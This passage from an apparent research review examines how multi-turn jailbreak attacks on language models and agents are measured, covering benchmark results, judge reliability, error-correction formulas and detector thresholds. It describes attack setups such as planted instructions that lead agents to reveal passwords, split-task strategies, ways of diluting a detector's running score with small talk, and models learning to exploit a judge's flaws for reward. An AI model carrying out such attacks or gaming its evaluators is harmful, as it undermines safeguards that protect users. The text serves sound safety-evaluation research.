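To separate the explanations, researchers can compare a conversation of *k* turns with *k* fresh single-turn attempts at the same objective. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *k*-turn conversations succeed no more often than this, they give the attacker no advantage over starting again *k* times.

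Evaluators have to do the calculation for each objective separately and then average the results. In the mixed example, fresh attempts with the same chances as the turns would achieve 57.7% of the objectives in ten tries. A ten-turn conversation that achieved 70% would beat them. Someone who put the average chance of 16% into the formula would get 82.5% and wrongly conclude that the conversation was worse than starting again.

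Fresh attempts alone cannot show whether later turns succeed because the attacker has learned from earlier replies or because the earlier messages have influenced the target model. To separate these effects, researchers need to vary whether the target model has access to the earlier messages and, separately, whether the attacker does.

| Test | Target remembers earlier messages | Attacker sees earlier replies | What could raise success |
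|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fresh attempts | No | No | More draws |
| Adaptive fresh attempts | No | Yes | More draws, learning |
| Scripted conversation | Yes | No | More draws, context |
| Adaptive conversation | Yes | Yes | All three |

A ten-turn jailbreak often has fewer chances to succeed than ten fresh attempts, because its early turns are often harmless by design, while every fresh attempt can contain the full request. If the two methods succeed equally often, the context built up over the conversation may have helped enough to make up for the turns used to prepare.

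### Learning when the target forgets

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests repeated attacks on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as reviewing code or answering customers' emails. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacker controls part of what the agent reads and tries to make the agent break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and has access to its earlier messages, the agent's replies and the scores. The agent starts afresh at every attempt with none of this in its context, so any gain from repeated attempts cannot come from a growing context.

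Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target, in a total of 945 runs. The hazard in the table below is the average over the attempts since the previous row, calculated from the published counts.

| Attempts allowed | Successful runs, out of 945 | Cumulative success | Average hazard per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 35 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
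| 5 | 48 | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% | 0.5% |

Cumulative success was still rising at the cap. Thirteen runs ended early without a success, and counting them all as successes would raise the final rate to 12.8%. After 15 attempts, cumulative success was 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Jain and colleagues had reported slightly higher rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

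The jump in the hazard after the first attempt is the most informative part of the table. If each objective had a fixed chance of success, a mixture of easy and hard objectives could only make the hazard fall, so something must have changed between the first attempt and the next two. The attacker may have learned from the first reply, or it may have opened cautiously.

Jain and colleagues directly tested the effect of learning in three of the scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, compared with none of 36 for attackers that could not see them. Both had the same cap of 15 attempts. Such a gap would very rarely arise by chance (p = 0.00007), although no successes in 36 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.6%.

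This is strong evidence that memory helps an attacker, but it doesn't show that memory helps every attacker equally. Claude accounted for 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 for two. The advantage may also come partly from avoiding repetition. An attacker that cannot see its own earlier messages may keep writing nearly the same one, which would make its 15 attempts much less useful than 15 different ones. A control group that saw its own messages but not the replies would separate this effect from the benefit of seeing the replies.

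A replay experiment suggests that the successes were not just luck. Jain and colleagues took the messages from 62 successful runs and sent them again, in the same order, to fresh sessions. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the original target, far more often than they would have if the attackers had just been lucky with messages that rarely work. They worked in only 12% of trials against the other two targets, so many attacks exploited a weakness of one particular model. However, attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

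The study also tested a target that retains the conversation. Claude was the attacker, and its instructions described a target that either starts afresh or retains the conversation. Each figure below is the attack success rate (ASR) over 54 runs.

| Attacker's instructions | Target starts afresh | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a target that starts afresh | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| Written for a target that remembers | 3.7% | 14.8% |

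With the first set of instructions, memory made the target safer. A target with memory can detect repeated attempts at the same thing. But 12 of the 14 successes the attacker lost came from a single scenario, in which the agent extracts tasks from a meeting transcript, so the result may not generalise.

With the second set of instructions, memory seemed to make the target less safe. The attack succeeded eight times with memory and twice without, though this difference could be chance (p is about 0.09, calculated from the published counts). The result fits the idea that context helps only an attacker that can use it. Even so, that attacker did much worse than the one that started afresh each time.

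The benchmark therefore gives good evidence for learning but little for context. However, it mostly tests agents that read planted instructions, and a chatbot led gradually towards a forbidden answer may behave differently.

### Longer scripts that cannot react

MultiBreak is closer to the scripted conversation in the table of tests. It contains 10,389 attack scripts of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful objectives. Each script fixes all the user's messages in advance, so the attacker cannot adapt to the replies during the test.

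Song and colleagues compared these scripts with single-message attacks on the same objectives. The scripts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. This growth may mean that a longer context weakens the model, but the researchers grouped the scripts by the number of turns required for a successful jailbreak, which could produce a similar pattern even if context had no effect.

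The gap between multi-turn and single-message success rates can grow with the number of turns even if each turn has the same chance of success as a single-message attack on the same objective. This happens when objectives are grouped by the turn at which the multi-turn attack first succeeds. Every group then has a multi-turn success rate of 100%, because it includes only objectives on which the attack succeeded. The group that first succeeds at turn six contains more hard objectives than the group that first succeeds at turn two, so single-message attacks on it succeed less often. The table shows the gap growing for two invented mixtures of objectives.

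| Chance of success per turn | Single-message ASR, two-turn group | Single-message ASR, six-turn group | Gap, two turns | Gap, six turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for half the objectives, 2% for the rest | 27.6% | 22.6% | 72 points | 77 points |
| 90% for half the objectives, 5% for the rest | 60.6% | 5.0% | 39 points | 95 points |

Grouping by the number of turns needed therefore biases the comparison towards showing a growing advantage. The bias is small in the first mixture and very large in the second, so its size in real data depends on how much the objectives differ.

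It is less certain that the bias affects MultiBreak this much. For each objective, the researchers asked an attack model for scripts of three randomly chosen lengths, rather than extending each conversation until it worked. They kept scripts that reached an average success rate of at least 75% across several models and judges, including some near misses that met the standard after being rewritten. If length made no difference, random lengths would spread easy and hard objectives evenly over the length groups. The filter would still exaggerate the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single messages, but that advantage would not grow with length.

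A smaller experiment avoids most of this problem. Song and colleagues chose 50 new objectives and had the attack models write scripts for them, apparently without keeping only the scripts that succeeded. They compared the scripts with the original single-message requests.

| Target model | Single message | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
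| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The scripts did better than single messages on all three models, but success did not rise steadily as conversations got longer. On Llama, it fell from 20.8% to 14.8% in the longer conversations. The samples are also small. An attack success rate of 8% on 50 objectives means four successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19% (calculated).

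Neither experiment compares multi-turn attacks with repeated fresh attempts at a single-message attack. Song and colleagues count a whole conversation as one trial, so a six-turn script gets six messages and a single-message attack gets one. In the smaller experiment, a trained attack model also rewrote the requests for the multi-turn scripts but not for the single messages. Better wording, more chances to get a harmful response, or the context from earlier turns could each explain the difference in success rates.

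Another of their results shows gains of up to 44.8% when attacks go from one turn to six, but it covers only the five harm categories with the lowest single-turn ASR. Some of those categories probably ranked lowest partly by chance, so they would tend to score higher in any second test.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The models' ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% under single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% under multi-turn attacks. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security. In its blog post on the report, Cisco concludes that companies need safeguards outside the model, and says the findings can inform its own product, AI Defense.

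Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test was much smaller, with 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all 15 models, or an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model (calculated from the totals).

Conley and Chang give each ASR an approximate 95% margin of error, from the usual formula for a proportion:

margin = 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ number of prompts or attacks)

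The largest single-turn margin of error is 2.11 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, which has a multi-turn ASR of 24.68%, the calculated margin for an average-sized sample of attacks is about 3.9 points. This assumes that attacks within a conversation are independent, but a conversation contains nearly five attacks on average. If those attacks tended to succeed or fail together, the true margin could approach 8.6 points, the calculated margin for 97 independent conversations.

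Even the larger margin is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.4's single-turn ASR of 2.74% and its multi-turn ASR. But it does matter for the ranking, because six of the models have multi-turn ASRs between 11.16% and 13.53%, which are too close together for a test of this size to put them in order.

The margins don't show why the two rates differ. The next table shows how many independent single-turn attempts would be enough to reach each model's multi-turn ASR if every prompt had the same chance of success.

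| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Equivalent single-turn attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 0.2 |

For the first four models, five to ten fresh attempts could produce the whole increase without learning or context. The real number would be higher because prompts differ in difficulty. So even a ninefold rise, like GPT-5.4's, is weak evidence for any cause other than extra attempts, although the calculation doesn't prove that extra attempts caused it.

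Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a lower ASR in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. Two other Amazon models also had lower rates in the multi-turn test, by about 34 and 35 percentage points. If both tests used the same objectives and opening messages, a longer conversation could not lower the cumulative success, so the tests must differ in more than the number of turns. Conley and Chang drew the single-turn and multi-turn attacks from differently organised collections, and they calculate the multi-turn ASR over attacks, not conversations.

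The report supports its narrower claim that a single-turn score is a poor guide to how a model will do in Cisco's multi-turn test. For eight of the 15 models, the two scores differed by more than 15 points, with the multi-turn score higher for five and lower for three. The report doesn't show how extra turns affect a given attack, which would require the same objectives in both tests and a success count for each turn.

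### Time to first jailbreak

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, ICML 2026) used survival analysis to study how quickly an attacker succeeds. Its automated test, STING, covers AI agents that can use tools such as web search or email. The test has 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 objectives.

The test works as follows.

1. A language model writes up to ten strategies for an objective, each of which divides the task into steps.
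2. An attacker model tries one strategy in a conversation of up to ten turns and adapts its messages to the replies.
3. Two judges check each reply, one for refusals and the other for completion of the current step.
4. If the target completes every step, the run ends with a jailbreak. Otherwise, the attacker moves on to the next strategy.

The time to first jailbreak is the position of the first strategy that works. The discovery curve shows the share of objectives for which at least one strategy has worked so far. It is a cumulative success curve with strategies in place of turns. If all ten strategies fail on an objective, that objective is censored.

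Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD) condenses the curve into one number by adding up its height at each strategy:

RMJD = discovery after strategy 1 + discovery after strategy 2 + ... + discovery after strategy 10

An objective scores 10 if the attacker achieves it with the first strategy, 1 if with the tenth, and 0 if never. RMJD is the average score across objectives. Suppose an attacker achieves half the objectives against each of two agents, always with the first strategy against one and always with the tenth against the other. Both agents have a final ASR of 50%, but the first has an RMJD of 5 and the second 0.5. The ASR alone would not show that the attacker had to do much more work against the second agent.

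By this measure, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next was the easiest of five targets to jailbreak, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Talokar and colleagues found a similar order when they scored the agent from 0 to 100 on how much of each harmful task it completed.

| Target | Single request | Up to 5 strategies | Up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
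| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

Doubling the number of strategies from five to ten added only 3 to 5 points for each target. A mixture of easy and hard objectives would produce this flattening, although later strategies may also have been worse than earlier ones or too similar to them.

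The comparison with a single request is less informative about the effect of turns. STING can send up to 100 messages per objective, and its score for each objective comes from the best strategy, so this score too can only rise with more tries. Repeating the single request 100 times, or sending 100 different versions of it, would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra tries.

Talokar and colleagues also used hazard ratios to compare attacks in different languages. A hazard ratio of 0.5 for a language means that, if no earlier strategy has produced a jailbreak, the next one is about half as likely to do so as it would be in English. Their statistical model gives each objective its own baseline hazard, so it compares languages within the same objective. This helps stop a few hard objectives from distorting the result, and researchers could compare defences in the same way.

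The study covered six languages and three models, which gives 18 comparisons with English. In 13 of them, the 95% confidence interval included 1, so the data show no clear difference. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu (the interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74). With 18 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one apparent difference on average.

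Talokar and colleagues read the conversations and found that in Telugu, Qwen3-Next often tried to carry out the harmful task but failed to finish it because it used its tools badly. A hazard counts only completed jailbreaks, so it can fall when a model is less competent. The lower hazard in Telugu therefore does not mean that Qwen3-Next is safer in that language.

STING's discovery curves also give limited information about turns, because they count strategies, and each strategy can take up to ten turns. A jailbreak during the first strategy may have taken a few turns or all ten, but it appears at the same point on the curve either way. Two targets with the same RMJD could therefore have taken very different numbers of turns to jailbreak.

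The attacker can learn and build up context within a strategy, but each new strategy starts a new conversation. A model also writes the strategies in advance, so earlier results don't influence later strategies. The discovery curve therefore rises from one strategy to the next mainly because the attacker gets more attempts, each with a different plan. Researchers would also need to publish the hazard for each turn of each strategy to show whether the danger grows within a conversation.

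## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An attack success rate (ASR) is only as reliable as the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. Human experts cost too much for tests that produce thousands of replies, so the judge is usually a language model. Two judges may disagree about the same conversation because they use different definitions of success or because one of them is wrong.

### What counts as success

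A judge can read only the last reply, each reply separately, or the whole conversation, and can give a yes-or-no verdict or a score. According to *JailMeter* (2026), some studies judge success by looking for refusal phrases, while others check whether the reply breaks a company's safety policy. *JailMeter* itself counts an attack as successful only if the model satisfies the malicious request as fully as it would a harmless one.

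Suppose the bookshop customer hears that the doctor is serving a life sentence and then asks outright whether the doctor is the murderer. The chatbot refuses to discuss the ending. The conversation now has four turns, and whether the attack counts as a success depends on the rule used to judge it.

| What the judge reads | What counts as success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply | The chatbot doesn't refuse | Failure |
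| Each reply separately | The chatbot doesn't refuse | Success at turn 1 |
| Each reply separately | The reply states who the murderer is | Failure |
| Whole conversation | The customer can tell who the murderer is | Success at turn 3 |
| Whole conversation | At least 4 out of 5 for how fully the chatbot answered | Unclear, because the answer was only implied |

The bookshop cares about what the customer has learned. Only a judge that reads the whole conversation and checks for this correctly identifies whether the attack succeeded and at which turn. A judge that looks for refusals counts a harmless list of guests as a successful attack, or misses the leak because the chatbot refused afterwards.

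Reading only the last reply is less of a problem if the attack stops at its first success, because the successful reply is then the last one. But the attack can only stop there if a judge checks every reply.

Replies that don't refuse a harmful request often don't give usable help either. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) had eight language models each sort the same 900 replies to single-message attacks into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference judge, classed 52.0% of the replies as something other than refusals, but only 16.9% as compliance. A paper could report either figure as its attack success rate. Across all eight judges, non-refusals ranged from 38.4% to 61.4% of replies, and compliant replies from 1.0% to 24.8%.

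Scores keep more information than yes-or-no verdicts, but researchers still need a cut-off to calculate an ASR, and different cut-offs can give different ASRs for the same replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of chatbots by the research organisation FAR.AI, scores each reply from 0 to 1 on how far it complies, how relevant it is to the objective, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An attack counts as successful if the first two scores are at least 0.75 and the third is at least 0.5.

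### The same attacks under different judges

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects the scores of the five multi-turn attack methods in their benchmark. They first scored each method with its own judge, then counted only the successes on which three judges agreed. The results against GPT-4o, with each method's original budget, were as follows.

| Attack method, by general type | ASR, own judge | ASR, all three judges |
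|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy, messages planned in advance, backs up when off course | 92.5% | 49.1% |
| Several strategies, messages written during the conversation | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| Fixed strategy, messages planned in advance, retries after a refusal | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Fixed strategy, messages written during the conversation | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| Several strategies, messages planned in advance | 64.8% | 43.4% |

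The ranking changed at both the top and the bottom. The method with the highest ASR dropped to third, and the one that had scored 86.8% dropped to last. The two methods with the largest falls use yes-or-no judges, which Zhang and colleagues describe as more permissive. The other three use a judge that scores harmfulness on a five-point scale.

However, requiring a unanimous verdict is a strict rule. The panel includes the methods' own judges, so the rule can only remove successes that those judges counted. If each of three judges independently recognised 90% of real successes, all three would recognise only 73% of them, while a majority would recognise 97% (calculated). The 17.6% figure is therefore not necessarily closer to the true success rate than the 86.8% figure.

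A lenient judge may also make an attack stop too soon. The attacker has no reason to continue once the judge marks a reply as a success, even if a few more turns would have produced a reply that all three judges would have marked as a success. The method that fell to 17.6% might have done better with a stricter judge during the attack.

Still, strictness alone doesn't easily explain why one method lost 13% of its successes and another 80% (calculated from the published rates). The choice of judge can also hide a real improvement in safety. With its own judge, the method at the top of the table had an ASR of 92.5% against GPT-4o and 81.1% against GPT-5, a relative fall of only 12%. With all three judges, its ASR fell from 49.1% to 20.8%, a relative fall of 58%. A company that tested a good defence with the lenient judge might conclude that it hardly worked.

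### How often judges agree with people

Researchers compare judges' verdicts with human labels, because comparing judges only with each other can't show which of them is right. The simplest measure is the share of replies on which the judge and the human agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts this share for the agreement expected by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance.

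Some judges do well by these measures. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judging methods on 400 human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly reported a success on 5.8% of failed attacks. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time, and the HarmBench classifier did so 88.3% of the time. The 400 replies came from the same work that introduced JADES, which may have helped it, but JADES also came first on a dataset from another source.

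Luo and Han compared four judges' verdicts with people's in two settings, one with defences and one without. The HarmBench judge agreed with people most often in both, at 82% and 90%, and the lowest agreement for any judge was 69%. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which covers Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, kappa between a model and human annotators was 0.81 to 0.84 for yes-or-no verdicts and lower for graded ones.

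When most attacks fail, a judge can agree with people often and still be useless. In Mu's second dataset, only 73 of 330 replies were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "failure" would agree with people 78% of the time (calculated). The JailbreakBench judge reached 85.5%, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. In a more extreme case, Bin Safi found that Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of 900 replies from another target model without reporting a single success. Claude Opus 5 reported 179 successes on the same replies. Llama tended to label harmful answers as evasions when the attack framed them as fiction or history. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many replies each judge put in each category, which exposes this failure without human labels.

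Most of this evidence comes from single-message attacks. Song and colleagues checked two judges, Llama Guard and a small OpenAI model, on their multi-turn scripts, and the results depended heavily on which model had written the replies.

| Target model | Llama Guard, agreement | Llama Guard, false successes | OpenAI judge, agreement | OpenAI judge, false successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.2% | 60.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% |
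| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 55.6% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 2.4% | 45.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.9% | 17.8% | 88.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.2% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 18.2% |

The columns for false successes give the share of failed attacks that the judge labelled successful. For DeepSeek, the published figures imply that people considered 134 of 149 attacks successful and that the OpenAI judge identified about five of those. Llama Guard's false-success rate of 60% is imprecise because it is based on only 15 failed attacks. Even so, a judge that works well on one model's replies but misses almost all the successful attacks on another can't be used to compare the two models fairly.

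The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%, three of the four judges scored between 51% and 59%. But people labelled only replies that another judge, a version of StrongReject, had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that judges classify easily, so the audit provides little evidence about accuracy on all replies and none about how many successes the StrongReject judge missed. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) harmful, which shows how unreliable a reported success can be.

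Human labels aren't perfect either. In the FAR.AI study, two people independently labelled a fifth of the 600 replies, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. The automated judge agreed with the final human labels 89.0% of the time. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so its mistakes would usually make a chatbot look safer than it is.

Using several judges, as Owiredu-Ashley did with a panel of three, reduces mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not those they share. In the 6,642-label audit, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of a multi-turn defence, found only moderate correlation between its judges, so it reported results under several of them. Reporting results this way at least shows whether an apparent improvement depends on the choice of judge.

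### How errors build up over a conversation

Suppose a judge checks every reply and wrongly marks 3% of harmless ones as successful attacks. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *T* harmless replies is 1 − 0.97^*T*.

| Replies checked | Chance of a false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 14.1% |
| 10 | 26.3% |
| 50 | 78.2% |

A model that never complied would therefore seem to have an ASR of 26.3% after ten turns. Its cumulative success curve would rise with every turn, although its hazard would stay at 3%. Retries and fresh starts add replies just as extra turns do. The last row corresponds to the larger budget in MT-JailBench.

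A detector could then look useful just by making conversations shorter. If it stopped every conversation with this model after three turns, the apparent ASR would fall from 26.3% to 8.7%. The vendor could report that the detector had prevented two thirds of successful attacks, even though no attack had succeeded without it.

Errors are probably not independent, though. If a judge misunderstands an objective, it may make the same mistake at every turn. In the extreme case, it is wrong about every reply in 3% of conversations and right about all the others, and the false success rate stays at 3% however long the conversations last. In a less extreme case, the judge errs on 30% of replies for a tenth of the objectives and never on the rest. Its average error is still 3% per reply, but its false success rate over ten turns is 9.7% (calculated). Since judges' accuracy varies so much by target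 and topic, the real figure is likely to be below 26.3%, but measuring the difference requires human labels for whole conversations.

The error rate may also change as a conversation gets longer. In *ObjexMT* (2025), six models read multi-turn jailbreaks and tried to identify the attacker's objective. They were 15 to 20 percentage points less accurate on conversations of five or six turns than on those of one or two, but improved again at seven or more, where attackers often restated the objective. A judge that can't identify the objective will struggle to tell whether the attack achieved it, though the two tasks are different.

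*ATTCK-R* (2026) argues that a multi-turn test protects against judge errors and estimates that about 5% of its reported successes are false. But the calculation allows only one chance for a serious false positive. If the chance were 5% at each turn, the chance of at least one over the paper's average of 4.5 turns would be about 21% (calculated).

Small differences between judges matter most when an attacker makes many attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) compares two judges on the same 12 million replies from a small model. One classified 0.3% as unsafe and the other 4.4%. If a judge wrongly flags a fixed share of safe replies, the measured success rate cannot fall below that share, however safe the model is.

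### Correcting for known errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the ASR. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly counts as failures. The observed rate combines real successes that the judge recognises with failures that it misreads:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

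Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The FAR.AI judge had a sensitivity of 76.4% and a specificity of 97.7%. Correcting for those error rates changes an observed ASR of 20% to (0.20 + 0.977 − 1) ÷ (0.764 + 0.977 − 1), or 23.9%, and an observed ASR of 5% to 3.6%. As attacks succeed less often, missed successes distort the ASR less and false successes distort it more. A defence that lowered the observed ASR from 20% to 5% would therefore have removed 85% of real successes, rather than the 75% calculated from the observed rates.

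These values are only an illustration. For two thirds of the sample, the FAR.AI researchers balanced the replies by the automated verdict, which changes the measured sensitivity and specificity. Anyone correcting a real ASR would first have to reweight the labels to match the proportions in the full test.

If a multi-turn test measures ASR over whole conversations, the judge's sensitivity and specificity must also be measured over whole conversations. Suppose the judge with a 3% error rate per reply reports success in 40% of ten-turn conversations, and recognises 95% of those in which the attack really succeeds. If its errors are independent, its specificity per conversation is 73.7%, and the corrected ASR is about 20%. Using the 97% specificity for single replies would give 40.2%, which would wrongly suggest that the judge's errors hardly mattered.

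Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and show how to calculate its uncertainty. With *n* test cases, *m0* human-labelled failures and *m1* human-labelled successes, the approximate variance is

[observed × (1 − observed) ÷ *n* + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ *m0* + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ *m1*] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

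Here "true" means the corrected estimate. Suppose a test has 200 objectives, a judge like FAR.AI's gives an observed ASR of 20%, and people have labelled 100 successes and 100 failures. The corrected ASR is 23.9%, with a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points. Using 800 labels would reduce the margin only to 7.7 points, so testing more objectives would help more than adding labels (calculated from the variance formula).

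Weaker judges need far more human labels. At a true ASR of 20%, the FAR.AI judge would need about 120 to keep the labels' contribution to the margin of error within 5 points. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would need about 1,180 (calculated). Both totals assume equal numbers of successes and failures. If a fifth of attacks work, people would have to read about 300 randomly chosen cases to find the 60 successes needed for the FAR.AI judge. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more successes or more failures, depending on which contributes more to the uncertainty.

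Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using the same sensitivity and specificity for different models. When the two add up to only slightly more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies any error in them. In one comparison on biology questions, using shared values led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

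Defences can also change a judge's error rate, because they can change how a chatbot writes. Suppose a defended chatbot gives long, sympathetic refusals, and the FAR.AI judge mislabels 5% of them as help. An observed attack success rate (ASR) of 5% would then mean a true ASR of zero, but correcting it with the specificity measured without the defence would give 3.6%. Researchers should therefore label conversations from both the defended and the undefended chatbot.

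### When the judge also guides the attacker

If the same judge steers the attacker and decides whether the attack succeeded, the attacker can raise its ASR by eliciting replies that the judge wrongly scores as successes. This happens because an attacker that keeps whatever scores well will keep these errors along with the real successes.

Experiments outside jailbreaking show how a model comes to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers trained models on maths problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward, and used the known answers to identify the judge's mistakes. They deliberately made one judge accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One model began to exploit this flaw at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another wrote only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned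 to exploit the flaw. An attacker likewise has to come across a judge's mistake before it can exploit it, and a larger budget and more varied messages make this more likely.

The 6,642-label audit found signs of the same problem in jailbreak tests. In one comparison, the judge gave the highest ASR to an attack that samples many slightly altered requests. That attack ranked lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of reported successes that people confirmed. As the attacks progressed, people did not consistently rate the replies as more harmful.

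A fairer test separates the judge that helps build an attack from the one that scores it. The formal description of a jailbreak test by Chouldechova and colleagues allows these judges to differ. A multi-turn test could work as follows.

1. One judge guides the attacker during the conversation.
2. A second judge scores the saved conversations, and the attacker never receives its verdicts.
3. People label a random sample of conversations from each version of the chatbot, including some that the second judge counted as failures.
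4. The researchers use these labels to correct each ASR and calculate its margin of error.

The human sample is essential because a second judge may make the same mistakes as the first. In the audit, three of the judges tested were right only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges got wrong.

The sample should also contain conversations that nobody used to tune the judge's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge of software projects that agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

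## False alarms, thresholds and the timing of detection

A detector has to act during a conversation, whereas a judge can wait until the end to decide whether the attack succeeded. The detector also has to avoid interrupting ordinary users. Its attack success rate (ASR) depends on how readily it intervenes, so any detector can get a low ASR by intervening so readily that it also stops many harmless conversations.

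### From a running score to a decision

The simplest detectors score each turn separately and stop the conversation the first time a score reaches the threshold. They miss attacks in which every turn looks only slightly suspicious.

Averaging the scores over the whole conversation has a different weakness, because an attacker can lower the average with small talk. Nine turns that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.9 average only 0.18. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a defence with several successive checks, cites an analysis that found averaging inherently inadequate.

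A running sum can accumulate weak evidence. The detector in *SafeDream* uses CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method from 1954 for noticing that a process has changed. It converts the risk *r* at each turn, a number between 0 and 1, into log-odds, log(*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)). It then subtracts κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations, and adds the result to the sum so far:

G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + log-odds at turn *t* − κ)

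The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so an attacker can't use a long and very innocent opening to offset later turns. An average harmless turn leaves the sum unchanged. Suppose κ is −2, a risk of about 12%, and a customer is working towards the murderer's name.

| Turn | Risk | Log-odds | Amount added | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 27% | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
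| 3 | 38% | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 38% | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

With a threshold of 4, the detector stops the conversation at turn 4, although no turn on its own looks more likely than not to be part of an attack. A threshold of 3 would stop it one turn earlier, but would also stop more conversations that are harmless.

### Comparing detectors at the same false refusal rate

Each threshold gives a different pair of error rates, so to compare defences fairly, researchers fix one rate and compare the other. A common choice is to compare the attack success rate (ASR) at a 5% false refusal rate (FRR).

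1. They run the detector on harmless conversations and record the highest score that each one reaches.
2. They set the threshold so that 5% of these conversations reach it.
3. They run the detector on attack conversations with that threshold and count the share in which the user still gets a harmful reply.

In the Conf-Guard study, Zhang and colleagues repeated this for several FRRs. The table gives the ASR for four existing classifiers on one of the study's datasets, in which GPT-4.1 attacked a version of GPT-5 instructed to comply on the last turn.

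| Classifier | 1% FRR | 5% FRR | 10% FRR | 15% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7.2% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| HarmBench | 23.1% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 14.4% |
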